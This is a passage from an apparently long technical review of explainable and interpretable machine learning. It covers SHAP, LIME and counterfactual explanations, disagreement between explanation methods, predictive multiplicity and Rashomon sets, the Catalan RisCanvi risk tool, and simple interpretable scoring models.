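When features overlap, a SHAP explanation depends heavily on whether the people whose values fill the gaps must resemble the person being scored. Suppose a model uses years of service but ignores pension contributions, which rise in lockstep with service, and a driver's short service accounts for 12 points of risk. The "interventional" version of SHAP fills gaps with values from the whole reference group. It gives pension contributions no credit, because changing them never changes the prediction. The "conditional" version uses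 only records that match what is already known about the driver. Because pension contributions reveal length of service, each feature gets 6 points. If a third feature tracks service equally well, each gets 4. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) proves that conditional SHAP can credit a feature merely for being correlated with one the model uses, and that the credit shrinks as duplicates are added.

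The interventional version is weak in a different way, because it runs the model on records of people who couldn't exist, such as someone with twenty years' service and a newcomer's pension. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, cites work by Slack and colleagues showing that a developer can exploit such records to make a biased model's explanations look harmless.

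*Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026), which is about students who use tutoring software, describes the choice as being true to the model or true to the data. The correlations come from how students behave, so a better estimator wouldn't remove them. An auditor who asks whether the pension figure affects anyone's score should probably use the interventional version, because the conditional one would give the wrong answer.

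### LIME: a simple formula that imitates the model nearby

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) builds a surrogate, a simple model that approximates the complex one for records similar to one person's. The software creates thousands of altered copies of the person's record and gets the complex model's prediction for each. It then fits a linear formula to those predictions, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original. The formula's coefficients serve as the reasons for the person's score.

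A linear formula gives each feature one fixed effect, so it can't represent the joint effect of the driver's long commute and low pay, and its coefficients depend on which records count as close to the driver's. The two-feature model has only four possible records. If all four count equally, the formula adds 20 points for a long commute and 12.5 for low pay. If nearly all the weight goes to the driver's record and the two that differ from it in one feature, those figures approach 32.5 and 25. The second formula matches the model for those three records, but it gives a colleague with normal pay and a short commute a resignation risk of −17.5%.

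Because the altered copies are random, the reasons also vary from run to run. Patel used LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that samples sets of features, to explain a fixed model's income predictions for 120 people from a 1994 US census extract. Across several repeats for each person, LIME's results were 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than KernelSHAP's.

KernelSHAP was more sensitive to how the data were prepared. When Patel grouped people's ages into a few bands before passing them to the model, the predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people. But for between 45% and 94% of people, depending on the bands, the class stayed the same while the credit given to age changed by more than it normally would between repeat runs. The order of the features hardly changed, and the top three typically stayed the same. An analyst can probably trust the order of SHAP reasons more than their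 values, at least under this kind of change.

### Counterfactuals: the smallest change that alters the result

A counterfactual explanation states the smallest change to a person's record that would have led to a different result. For a record x and a cut-off c, the software looks for the record x′ closest to x that has a predicted risk below c.

Suppose managers speak to everyone with a risk of 25% or more. The driver would have stayed off their list with normal pay (a 15% risk) or a short commute (7.5%). Anyone with access to the model can check both claims by running the altered records through it. This kind of explanation is close to what the EU judges suggested in the Austrian credit case, and it would have included the credit-use figure that the Shapley letter left out.

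There may still be several answers. Whether the pay rise or the shorter commute is the smaller change depends on how the company weighs pounds against minutes. With a cut-off of 10%, only the shorter commute would be enough. If either of two facts is enough to put someone on the list, changing only one won't take them off it, so the explanation has to name both. Without restrictions, the software may propose an impossible change, such as being ten years older. Thackshanaramana adds that the advice depends on the type of model, so two models that classify a person identically may produce different advice.

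And because the model's predictions aren't causal, none of these statements shows whether a raise would persuade the driver to stay.

### Methods that disagree about the same prediction

Analysts often run several explanation methods on one prediction and compare the results. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US companies. Twenty-two said they almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. One recalled a loan denial where a past bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another.

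To measure how often this happens, Krishna and colleagues applied six methods to several models. Two of the methods were LIME and KernelSHAP, and the other four use gradients, which measure how fast the prediction changes as a feature changes slightly. The data included 4,937 defendants with seven features each, where the models predicted whether COMPAS would rate someone as high risk, and 1,000 German loan applicants with twenty features each. One of their measures is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common:

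feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

For a neural network trained on the defendants, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for multiple people, meaning that the two methods tended to rank the features in opposite orders. Disagreement was generally stronger for the loan applicants, possibly because there were more features to rank. Compared with logistic regression, a simple linear method, the neural network showed similar or stronger disagreement. Feature agreement looked somewhat better than the other measures, but this is inevitable with so few features, since any two lists of five features out of seven share at least three.

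Krishna and colleagues also showed conflicting explanations to 25 people from universities and companies, most of whom had used explanation methods in their work, and asked which explanation they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either applied an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

Some of the disagreement comes from different assumptions rather than error. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every method of this kind rests on assumptions, for example about the reference group or what makes two records close, and that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two methods is correct until those assumptions are stated. The driver's three sets of Shapley values are an example. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it doesn't help someone who receives a single list without the assumptions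 behind it. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions along with the result.

### Reasons that change when the model is retrained

Overlapping features cause problems even when the analyst uses only one method. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable when the model is retrained, and complete (free of ties). A retrained model may rely on the other of two overlapping features, as with short service and low pay grade. The ranking must then either flip or be wrong about some of the models, unless it declares the two features tied.

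Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five overlapping income features, such as salary and bonus, and trained 25 models on them. For 43.2% of 6,602 rejected applicants, the top reason for rejection depended on which model the lender used. The most common swap was between salary and bonus, so a rejection letter that gave the reason as "income" would have avoided at least part of the problem.

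Correlation alone doesn't produce this instability. In 32,581 real loans from the online lender Lending Club, Caraker and colleagues found no unstable pairs, because the correlated features clearly differed in importance. Of 77 public datasets, 68% showed some instability.

They propose training many models, averaging the SHAP values, and reporting ties where the average can't separate two features. On the German loan data, two features that had swapped places in 40% of comparisons stopped doing so once the analysts averaged over 25 models. But the average describes a whole group of models, while the rejection came from one of them. Unless the lender also made its decisions with the average of the models, it would be giving applicants reasons drawn partly from models that played no part in their case.

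Different types of model can also produce different explanations for the same prediction. Thackshanaramana made 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets between models that gave the same yes-or-no prediction. In 35.4% of them, the rank correlation between the two models' SHAP values was below 0.5. Some of this divergence is unsurprising, because two models can give the same yes-or-no prediction even if one estimates the person's risk at 51% and the other at 95%.

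### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects what the model does with a particular record. Researchers usually test this by changing features and recording how the prediction responds, but two popular tests can give opposite results.

Suppose a resignation model starts at 10%. It adds 30 points if an employee has a new manager, was turned down for an internal post, or both, and it adds 5 points for a long commute. An employee with all three gets 45%. One explanation of that score names the new manager as the reason, and a rival one names the commute.

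| Named reason | Prediction without that feature | Prediction with only that feature |
|---|---|---|
| new manager | 45% (no change) | 40% (close to 45%) |
| long commute | 40% (5 points lower) | 15% (far from 45%) |

A comprehensiveness test removes the named feature and measures how far the prediction falls, so it ranks the commute higher. A sufficiency test keeps only the named feature and measures how much of the prediction remains, so it ranks the new manager higher. Shanklin and colleagues proved that these two tests and a third can each rank a pair of explanations in the opposite order to the others. They conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. "Because of your new manager" could mean that the prediction depends on the new manager or that a new manager is enough to produce it, and the organisation has to decide which it is claiming before it picks a test.

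The problem also occurs in real comparisons. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues scored their eight versions of Shapley values on several datasets. The version that fills gaps with zeros did best on a test that removes features, but a version that fills them from records with particular model outputs did best on a test that adds features back.

Another approach is to invent data for which the right answer is known. Katakam generated outcomes from a formula that used only some of 20 features, trained a neural network on them, and compared each method's ranking with the true one. A perfect match would score 1:

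| Rule behind the data | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| linear | 0.642 | 0.696 |
| curved effects, few features | 0.511 | 0.358 |
| interacting features | 0.466 | 0.230 |

With interacting features, SHAP gave about half of its credit to features irrelevant to the outcome, and LIME gave 63%. These figures are probably too harsh, because Katakam judged the explanations against the rule behind the data, whereas an explanation is supposed to describe the fitted network. The network matched its training data perfectly but got only 84% of new cases right on the interaction task, so it had presumably learned some noise, which a faithful explanation should credit. For the two harder tasks, Katakam also calculated the right answers from gradients, which may favour gradient-based methods, including Katakam's own new method, which came out ahead. These problems less easily account for the drop in accuracy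 from linear to interacting data.

Some tests retrain the model. In one, analysts blank out the features that an explanation method ranks highest, retrain the model and measure how much accuracy it loses. On census and credit-card data, Katakam found that five methods differed by less than 3% on this test, so the choice of method matters much less for an overall ranking than for one person's reasons. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) removes the most important feature before retraining. In the COMPAS data this is the number of prior crimes, so any explanation of the new model that still cites prior crimes must be wrong. This test is useful for checking explanations written by language models, which may name whatever sounds plausible.

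### Finding errors without a complete explanation

An explanation can be incomplete and still expose a fault. Suppose SHAP attributes a large part of many employees' scores to their use of the side door, which future leavers happened to use in March. Without knowing whether the door should account for 6 points or 9, an analyst can remove the feature, refit the model and test it on the next year's staff to find out whether the link was a coincidence. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) takes roughly this position and treats explanations as signals to use alongside other ways of debugging and checking a model.

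The defence depends on that second step. A test can confirm or refute a suspicious reason, but a list of innocent-looking reasons is weak evidence that the model is sound. The list may attribute one feature's influence to a correlated feature, or the developer may have deliberately made it look harmless.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) goes much further, arguing that post-hoc methods struggle to be both accurate and understandable, and that in some high-stakes settings the accountability they offer is "worse than useless". This criticism is most convincing where the explanation is the end product, such as a letter to an applicant or a chart in front of a caseworker, because nobody tests it. Across 3,735 case reviews, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found that explanations made reviewers more confident but no more accurate. The criticism is much less convincing in the case of the analyst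 and the side door.

The evidence therefore supports using SHAP and similar methods to look for faults and to rank roughly what matters across a workforce, provided that the analyst groups overlapping features. The safest statement to give the person affected is a counterfactual that someone has checked by rerunning the model, since it is at least true of that model. A short list of main reasons is defensible if it names the comparison group and the organisation has checked for joint effects like the one in the loan example. The evidence doesn't support treating such a list as advice on what would change someone's behaviour, or as proof that a model ignores race. An organisation that needs firmer answers may do better with a model simple enough to read.

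### Looking inside the network

Other researchers try to work out what the internal parts of a neural network compute. Most of this work concerns language models, but in 2026 several groups began studying networks for tables of data, such as personnel records. So far they have mostly studied TabPFN, which its developers trained in advance on artificial tables. Given a company's past cases and a new one, TabPFN makes a prediction about the new case without further training on the company's data.

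Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026), in *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, gave TabPFN problems with known formulas and found traces of the formulas' coefficients and intermediate results in its internal activity. These traces show that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) therefore examines which components cause particular computations, and describes itself as the first causal analysis of its kind for this type of model.

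*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares TabPFN with a similar network, TabICL. TabPFN uses something like a weighted vote among past cases, while TabICL compares the new case with a typical example of each outcome. A company using TabPFN might one day be able to tell an employee which former colleagues' records counted most in the vote. But TabPFN's weights correlate only loosely with how similar the cases are (0.34), so those colleagues might not be much like the employee.

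Combining this research with the older methods doesn't yet work well either. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP to 116 patterns inside a neural network, then altered the patterns directly to measure their effects. In the simpler of two set-ups, SHAP's estimates of importance had a correlation of 0.256 with the measured effects. Its estimates of whether a pattern pushed the output up or down had no detectable correlation with them.

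So far, researchers can use this work to learn about a network's general method, but it gives a lender or employer no reliable explanation of one person's score. It also adds little for boosted trees, where anyone with access can already read every question. Understanding a model's workings better would not settle how to divide a joint effect either. The two-feature table was fully visible from the start, and the driver's reasons still depended on the comparison group.

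## Why do equally accurate models disagree about the same person?

Even a complete explanation of the route planner's 0.71 would describe only one model. The logistics company could have trained many others that did just as well on the 1,000 held-back records, and some of them might have left the planner off the managers' list. Equally accurate models can give the same person different predictions, which is called predictive multiplicity.

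### From Breiman's formulas to the Rashomon set

Many different formulas can fit the same data almost equally well. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, named this problem after the film *Rashomon*, in which four people give very different testimony about the same incident. Suppose an analyst has 30 features and wants the most accurate formula that uses only five. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and usually many of the resulting formulas have an error within 1% of the lowest. Breiman gave three as an illustration. Only one feature appeared in more than one of them, so the features that seemed to matter depended on the formula chosen.

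Small changes in training can produce a different model with similar accuracy. Breiman found that removing a random 2–3% of the training data could produce a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. A small neural network trained 100 times from different random starting weights reached 32 distinct solutions with about equal error.

Breiman mainly wanted to know which explanation to believe. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, turned to the people who receive the predictions. They start from what most authors now call the Rashomon set, which is all models of a given kind whose error lies within a small margin of the best one:

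R(ε) = {h in H : L(h) ≤ L(h₀) + ε}

H is a class of models, such as every possible points score with five lines, and h₀ is the best model in it. L(h) is the error rate of model h, and ε is a margin of error, such as one percentage point. A prediction problem has predictive multiplicity if at least one model in H with an error rate of at most L(h₀) + ε gives someone a different prediction from h₀. Marx and colleagues usually set ε above zero because a model that did slightly worse on past data may do better on new people.

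### How far two models can disagree

Suppose two yes-or-no models each misjudge 200 of 1,000 applicants. With only two possible answers, the models disagree about an applicant exactly when one of them is wrong and the other is right. Their disagreement therefore depends on how many mistakes they share:

| Applicants both models misjudge | Applicants they disagree about |
|---|---|
| 200 | 0 |
| 100 | 200 |
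| 40 | 320 |
| 0 | 400 |

The third row assumes that the two models' mistakes are unrelated, so the second model would misjudge 20% of the 200 applicants the first one misjudged. In every row with any disagreement, each model is right about exactly half of the disputed applicants, so overall accuracy of 80% gives the organisation no reason to believe one model over the other in these cases.

Marx and colleagues measure disagreement across the Rashomon set in two ways. Discrepancy is the largest share of people whose prediction would change if the organisation switched to one other model in the set. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one model in the set. Ambiguity can be much higher than discrepancy, because different models may change the predictions of different people. In a toy example with 100 cases and four equally accurate models, any two models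 disagree about 50 cases, but all 100 predictions depend on the choice of model.

The discrepancy between the best model and a rival, meaning the share of people they classify differently, provably can't exceed 2L(h₀) + ε, where L(h₀) is the best model's error rate and ε is the margin by which the rival's may be higher. With an error rate of 20% and a margin of one percentage point, the limit is 41%. Among 1,000 people, the best model could misjudge 200 and its rival a completely different 210, so they would disagree about 410.

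Disagreement between models can be well below the theoretical limit and still affect many people. Marx and colleagues searched for rival linear models on data about 5,380 defendants, collected for a study of COMPAS. The best model made wrong predictions for 32.7% of them, and the theoretical limit on its disagreement with a rival was about 66%. A rival with an error rate within one percentage point of the best model's changed 17% of predictions, and 44% of people would have got a different prediction from at least one such rival. Across eight datasets on reoffending and missed court hearings, the share of people affected in this way ranged from 4% to 53%.

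Analysts find much more disagreement when they search for it deliberately. When Marx and colleagues trained 1,100 linear models with different settings, they found an ambiguity of 10% in the same COMPAS data, compared with 44% from the deliberate search. A company that tries a few alternative models and sees little disagreement may therefore be missing much of it.

### The chance that two models agree about one person

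Ambiguity treats a person the same way whether one model in a hundred dissents or fifty do. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measure the split for each person. They draw many random samples from the training data, so that some records appear twice and others not at all, and train a model on each. Self-consistency is the probability that two of these models, picked at random, give the person the same prediction. If B₁ of B models predict yes and B₀ predict no, the estimate is:

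self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / [B(B − 1)]

If 90 of 100 retrained models put the route planner on the list and 10 don't, the planner's self-consistency is 1 − 1,800/9,900, or 0.82. An even split gives about 0.5, the lowest possible value, and the prediction then depends almost entirely on which model the company happened to train.

In the COMPAS data, all 100 of Cooper and colleagues' simple linear models predicted that one defendant would reoffend, but they split evenly over another. The team also tested random forests, which average many decision trees, much as the company's 500-tree model does. With these, about half of the defendants had a self-consistency below 0.7, and for nearly a quarter it was effectively 0.5. Averaging trees within one model therefore doesn't guarantee a stable prediction when the training records vary.

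### Equal in testing, different in use

A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many models that perform equally well on data held back for testing. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, link this to Rashomon sets but are concerned mainly with how the models behave after testing. They trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, for tasks including medical imaging and predictions from patient records. Models with equivalent test results behaved differently on particular groups of people or on altered inputs.

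This differs from the cohort problem in Chicago, where the world had changed. D'Amour and colleagues found that identically trained models often fail in different ways, whereas a changed world alone should make them all fail in roughly the same way. At the logistics company, one model might rely on commuting time and another on badge times that identify a particular depot. Both could predict resignations equally well at existing sites but disagree about everyone at a new one. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing directly for the behaviour an organisation needs, which here is accuracy at unfamiliar depots.

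### Reversed decisions and different reasons

Multiplicity connects the loss of reproducibility with the loss of explainability. Suppose the company retrains its model in June with a new random seed, and the new version is equally accurate. The planner drops off the list although nothing in their record has changed. An auditor could still recompute the old score from the saved model, but someone who repeated the training might not get the old decision.

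The reasons can change even if the decision stays the same, as they did for many rejected applicants in the loan simulation by Caraker and colleagues. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, call this decision-basis multiplicity. They trained groups of 100 neural networks and varied one random element at a time: the starting weights, the order of the training records, or the units that the software temporarily switches off during training. Varying the starting weights often left fewer networks close to the best accuracy, yet those few disagreed more in their predictions. The number of good models is therefore a poor guide to how much they disagree. On data in tables, different starting weights also tended to produce the least overlap in the most important features. (Those tables held sound recordings, handwritten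 digits and artificial waveforms, so the effect may be larger or smaller for personnel files.)

Even very simple models can be equally accurate and disagree about the same person. Marx and colleagues present two linear models that predict rearrest, both with an error rate of 33.4% on held-back data. Being 25 or younger adds 0.5 points to the score in one model and 10.3 in the other.

### RisCanvi: milder disagreement than the worst case

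Prisons in Catalonia have used a risk tool called RisCanvi since 2009. It combines 20 fixed facts about a prisoner, such as their age when they first offended, with 23 that can change, such as education, and places the person at low, medium or high risk of returning to prison. Staff consider the result when assessing requests for parole or changes to the conditions of a sentence. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied how much similar models would disagree about these prisoners.

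Singh and Castillo first had to establish who had reoffended. RisCanvi's label is whether a person goes back to prison to serve a sentence for a new crime within five years of release. A return to prison isn't enough, because courts are slow and some people go back for a crime they committed before their earlier sentence. Singh and Castillo wrote a program to apply the legal rules. Researchers at the Catalan justice department checked samples of its labels and explained the errors, and the two sides repeated this until the labels matched. The labels cover 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019, 39% of which ended in reoffending by this definition. This label is probably a better proxy than the arrests COMPAS uses, but it still leaves out crimes that never led to prison.

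Singh and Castillo then looked for simple scoring systems, like the logistics company's points score, in which progress in rehabilitation could never raise a person's predicted risk. They searched from ten random seeds among models whose error was within one percentage point of the best they had found, and kept those with the smallest differences in error rates between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. This gave them 78 models.

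To judge how much these models disagree, they worked out the lowest average agreement that any set of K yes-or-no models can have:

average agreement ≥ 1 − [μ(K − μ) − δ(1 − δ)] / [K(K − 1)/2]

Here μ is the average number of models that misjudge a person, and δ is the part of μ after the decimal point. For two models with 20% error, the formula gives 60%, which matches the 400 disputed applicants in the example above. For a very large set with the same error, the minimum is 68%, because with so many models, some mistakes must fall on the same people. For 78 models that each misjudge 35% of people, roughly the error of Singh and Castillo's basic scoring systems on new cases, the minimum is about 54%.

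Actual agreement was 91% among the 1,881 people released in 2019. Nearly 70% of them got the same prediction from all 78 models, and most of the disputed cases were close to the cut-off. Singh and Castillo suggest that the extra requirements on rehabilitation and group differences may have narrowed the choice of models.

Wholesale disagreement seems to be rare, but for about 30% of people at least one model's prediction still differed from the others, which is not far from the 44% in the COMPAS data. The true share may be higher, because Singh and Castillo searched for models that treat groups alike, not for models that would reverse a given person's prediction. The points for individual features also varied a lot between the 78 models, so two models could make the same prediction about a prisoner for quite different reasons.

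### Does multiplicity make a decision arbitrary?

An organisation usually defends a model by pointing to its accuracy. But accuracy doesn't explain why a person got one result if an equally accurate model would have given them the opposite. The cause may be a random seed, which has nothing to do with the person. Marx and colleagues conclude that people in this position should have a say in the choice of model and be able to contest its predictions.

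Model disagreement may also affect some groups more than others. In data on rearrest for violent crimes, Marx and colleagues found that predictions depended on the choice of model for 72.9% of African-American defendants, compared with 37.2% of white defendants.

An organisation can choose among equally accurate models for another good reason, such as fairness between groups. This makes the choice less arbitrary, but may not narrow it to one model. When Marx and colleagues used the gap in accuracy between African-American and other defendants to break ties, 102 models were still within 1% of the best result.

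Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022) argue in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* that equally accurate models disagree about the same person only because analysts restrict themselves to one kind of model, such as linear formulas. If two models give substantially different probabilities to many people, analysts can use the data to show that at least one model is wrong and to improve it. An organisation that knows of such a disagreement and doesn't try to resolve it has therefore stopped improving its models too early.

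This seems right about large disagreements, but it helps less near a cut-off, where a difference of one percentage point can reverse a decision. The charge of arbitrariness is most convincing when good models split almost evenly on a person, and weak when only one model in a hundred gives a different result.

### Averaging models or drawing lots

The oldest remedy is to train many models and combine their predictions, which Breiman recommended for more stable and accurate results. Cooper and colleagues add the option of giving no prediction. They retrain a model on many samples of the data and abstain when the resulting models disagree too much about a person. This made the remaining predictions more consistent and accurate.

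Somebody then has to decide the cases without a prediction, and there may be many. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) points out that if an organisation abstains whenever a competing model conflicts, the share of these cases equals the ambiguity, which would be 44% for the COMPAS data. Abstaining only when the models split almost evenly would leave fewer cases to decide, but the organisation would be making some predictions on which the models disagree.

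Even with averaging, two small groups of models from the same training procedure can disagree about someone near the cut-off (Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, 2026, *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*). Models can also agree and all be wrong, so a company that checks only disputed cases will miss their shared mistakes. In tests with language models, Banerjee and colleagues found that combining several models instead of using one substantially reduced the risk that wrong predictions would go unchecked, and sent only moderately more cases to human experts. But combining models makes a person's result harder to explain, because it depends on every model in the group.

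An organisation could instead draw a model at random for each person. Everyone would face the same lottery, and nobody would lose out permanently because of one random seed. But two applicants with identical records could get opposite answers, and the decision would be reproducible only if the organisation recorded each draw. Singh and Castillo cite research in which the people affected often disliked randomisation. Among the Catalan releases, choosing a model at random was also less accurate than giving each person the lowest score, when both outcomes were weighted equally.

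### Correcting models until they agree

Roth and colleagues use each disagreement to correct the models. Suppose models A and B predict resignations, and A gives a much higher risk than B to 300 employees. For this group, A predicts 50% on average and B predicts 25%, but 30% actually resigned. The analysts subtract 20 percentage points from A's prediction for everyone in the group, which lowers its average squared error there by 0.2², or 0.04. They then look for the next large group on which the models differ. Each correction reduces the error by at least a fixed amount, and the error can't fall below zero, so the process must end with two models that nearly agree about nearly everyone.

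*Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) describes the same procedure and mentions a later extension that also makes the models agree on the best action for each person. This matters because predictions of 49% and 51% are almost the same but lead to opposite decisions when the cut-off is 50%.

Agreement between models doesn't mean that their predictions are true. Roth and colleagues compare a world in which every day has a 50% chance of rain with one in which God chose the wet days at random before time began. Nobody could tell the two worlds apart from records of rainfall. Similarly, two models may agree that the planner has a 30% risk, but their agreement doesn't show that this number is a fact about the planner. The models will also still disagree about a few people. Roth and colleagues suggest that if the models agree about 99% of people, the organisation can afford a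 panel of experts for the other 1%, or can give them the more favourable prediction.

In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) extend the idea to a collection of models. They repeatedly take the pairs that disagree most, check which model in each pair does worse on the disputed cases, and move its predictions towards the recorded outcomes and the collection's original average. This often brought disagreement close to zero while accuracy remained competitive. The adjusted predictions don't follow a simple formula, so Haghighat and colleagues suggest training one readable model to imitate them, though this may bring back some error.

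One of their optional steps is harder to defend for data about people. It reverses a recorded outcome in the training data when the models' average prediction strongly contradicts it. An employee who resigned unexpectedly could then appear in the data as having stayed.

Routine recalibration can increase disagreement between models. Analysts recalibrate a model so that, for example, about 30% of people with a predicted risk of 30% have the outcome. In *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?*, Cavus (2026) tested recalibration on nine credit datasets. It reduced disagreement when the models were badly calibrated, but could increase it when they were already well calibrated, particularly when a flexible method had few cases to learn from. Cavus also warns that someone could pick the adjustment that gives a particular applicant the desired result while the model's overall figures still look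 fine.

### Giving each person the most favourable score

Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the 78 models produces. They base this on the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant, and describe it as a built-in appeal, since prisoners usually can't find out that an equally good model would have scored them lower.

| On people released in 2019 | Wrongly flagged, of those who did not reoffend | Missed, of those who did |
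|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi as now used | 5.2% | 84.3% |
| Basic scoring systems | 43.0% | 17.0% |
| Lowest score of 78 models | 27.8% | 31.1% |

Compared with the basic scoring systems, the policy would have wrongly flagged about 200 fewer people and missed about 75 more who reoffended. If both kinds of error count equally, accuracy hardly changes (70.6% with the policy, 70.0% without), so the policy mainly trades one kind of error for the other. Whether that is better depends on how one weighs unnecessary time in prison against new crimes.

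Part of the benefit may come from offsetting a bias in the training data rather than from multiplicity. The data included people released between 2015 and 2018 who had already reoffended, but left out those who hadn't, because their five years were not yet up. Models trained on such data tend to predict too much reoffending, and taking the lowest score counteracts this. A stricter cut-off for a single model might have much the same effect.

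The policy preserves some explainability because each score comes from one readable model, though different prisoners' scores may come from different models. It also requires fixing the set of models in advance, since adding a model can lower scores but never raise them. It would not work well for scarce goods such as jobs, where the employer can't give every applicant the benefit of the doubt. Where a high score brings help, as it might at the logistics company, the most favourable score could be the highest.

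### Reporting disagreement for each person

An organisation can also keep its model and report how contested each prediction is. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, argue that this would help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document their accuracy. Their measure, the conflict ratio, is the share of good models on the losing side of the vote:

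conflict ratio = min(n₁, n₀) / (n₁ + n₀)

Here n₁ is the number of models that predict yes, and n₀ is the number that predict no. The models split 90 to 10 on the planner, so the ratio is 0.1. An even split gives 0.5. Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend that providers give their customers a tool to calculate this ratio for anyone the system assesses. The customer could then send cases where the models are closely split to a human reviewer, which helps only if the reviewer judges them better than the model does.

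The calculation need not take much computing power. For one type of small decision tree, software can list the entire Rashomon set, which contained more than two million trees for the COMPAS data. The trees in that full set gave conflicting predictions for 52% of people. Frohnapfel and colleagues found conflicting predictions for 48% using only 500 trees. They got the best results when they varied both the training settings and the sample of records, and missed many of these people when they kept the records fixed.

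A ratio of zero may still mean only that the analysts trained too few different models. The result also depends on how much less accurate than the best model another model can be and still count as "equally good". In an experiment with US employment data, Frohnapfel and colleagues accepted models up to ten percentage points less accurate than the best. This wide margin probably increases the conflict they found.

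Frohnapfel and colleagues' reading of the law is plausible but not the only one. They rely on passages that call for information about accuracy for "specific persons", but the Act's full phrase is "specific persons or groups of persons", so a provider could argue that figures for groups are enough. They acknowledge that their advice to the organisations using these systems goes beyond what the Act currently requires.

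## How much accuracy would a simpler model lose?

When many models predict equally well, at least one of them may be interpretable, meaning simple enough for a person to follow the whole calculation. Rudin (2018) uses this idea in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* to argue that organisations should replace opaque models with interpretable ones rather than try to explain them. Whether an organisation should do this depends largely on how much accuracy it would lose.

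### The case for replacing opaque models

Rudin is concerned with high-stakes decisions, such as bail, parole and medical treatment. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A post-hoc explanation of an opaque model is bound to be wrong about some people.
2. An opaque model makes it hard for staff to allow for facts it leaves out, or to notice mistakes in the facts they enter.
3. An interpretable model avoids these problems, because the model is its own explanation.
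4. For tables of data with meaningful features, some interpretable model is usually about as accurate as the best opaque one.
5. So organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions.

A summary or imitation that matched an opaque model for everybody would itself be an equally good model, and the organisation could simply use it instead. If it matches the model for only 90% of people, it is wrong about one person in ten. This argument is too strong when applied to every explanation. The statement "With a pay rise on record, you would have stayed off the list" can be exactly true of an opaque model, although it covers only one change for one person.

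COMPAS illustrates the problems that omitted facts and data entry errors can cause. It doesn't consider how serious the current charge is. Judges are supposed to allow for this, but Rudin suspects that many don't know they have to. COMPAS can also need more than 130 entries per person. If staff get 1% of entries wrong, the chance of at least one mistake on a 130-entry form is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or 73%, compared with 5% on a form with five entries.

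Rudin calls it a myth that a model must be harder to understand to be more accurate. She criticises a diagram from DARPA, the US military's research agency, which was not based on data and shows models becoming steadily less accurate as they become easier to explain. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms that Rudin's team tried on a fixed dataset differed in accuracy by at most 1%. The team gained more by studying its models, which helped it find errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data had arisen. The most accurate models it found were small ones with meaningful features.

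Theory also gives a reason to expect accurate simple models. A dataset's Rashomon set is all the models with close to the lowest error. If this set is large and varied, some of its models are probably close to a simple formula. Rudin presents this as a likely explanation and doesn't claim that every dataset has such a set. Even when an accurate simple model exists, it may be hard to find.

### Points scores, short trees and additive models

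To fit an interpretable model, software usually adds a penalty for complexity to the ordinary measure of error. For a decision tree or a list of rules, it looks for the model with the lowest value of:

share of training records misclassified + λ × size of the model

Size can be measured as the number of rules. λ (lambda) is then the increase in error rate the analyst will accept to make the model one rule shorter. With λ = 0.01 and the logistics company's 4,000 training records, an extra rule is worth having only if it reduces the number of errors by more than 40.

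A short decision tree for predicting resignations might first check whether someone has under two years' service. For those who do, it then checks whether they have a new manager. For everyone else, it checks whether the company turned them down for an internal post. Older software adds whichever condition helps most at each step and never reconsiders it, so it can end up with 200 conditions where five would do. Newer programs search for the best tree or list as a whole. They stay fast by proving that large groups of trees or lists can't contain the best one, so they don't need to try them.

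A points score is a linear formula with small whole-number weights. RiskSLIM, a program that fits such scores, chooses a weight between −10 and 10 for each feature and minimises:

(1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢsᵢ)) + λ × number of non-zero weights

Here n is the number of people, sᵢ is person i's total, including a constant, and yᵢ is 1 for someone who left and −1 for someone who stayed. With 30 candidate features there are 21³⁰ possible sets of weights, a 40-digit number. Rudin warns that the shortcut of rounding an ordinary linear model's weights tends to produce less accurate scores.

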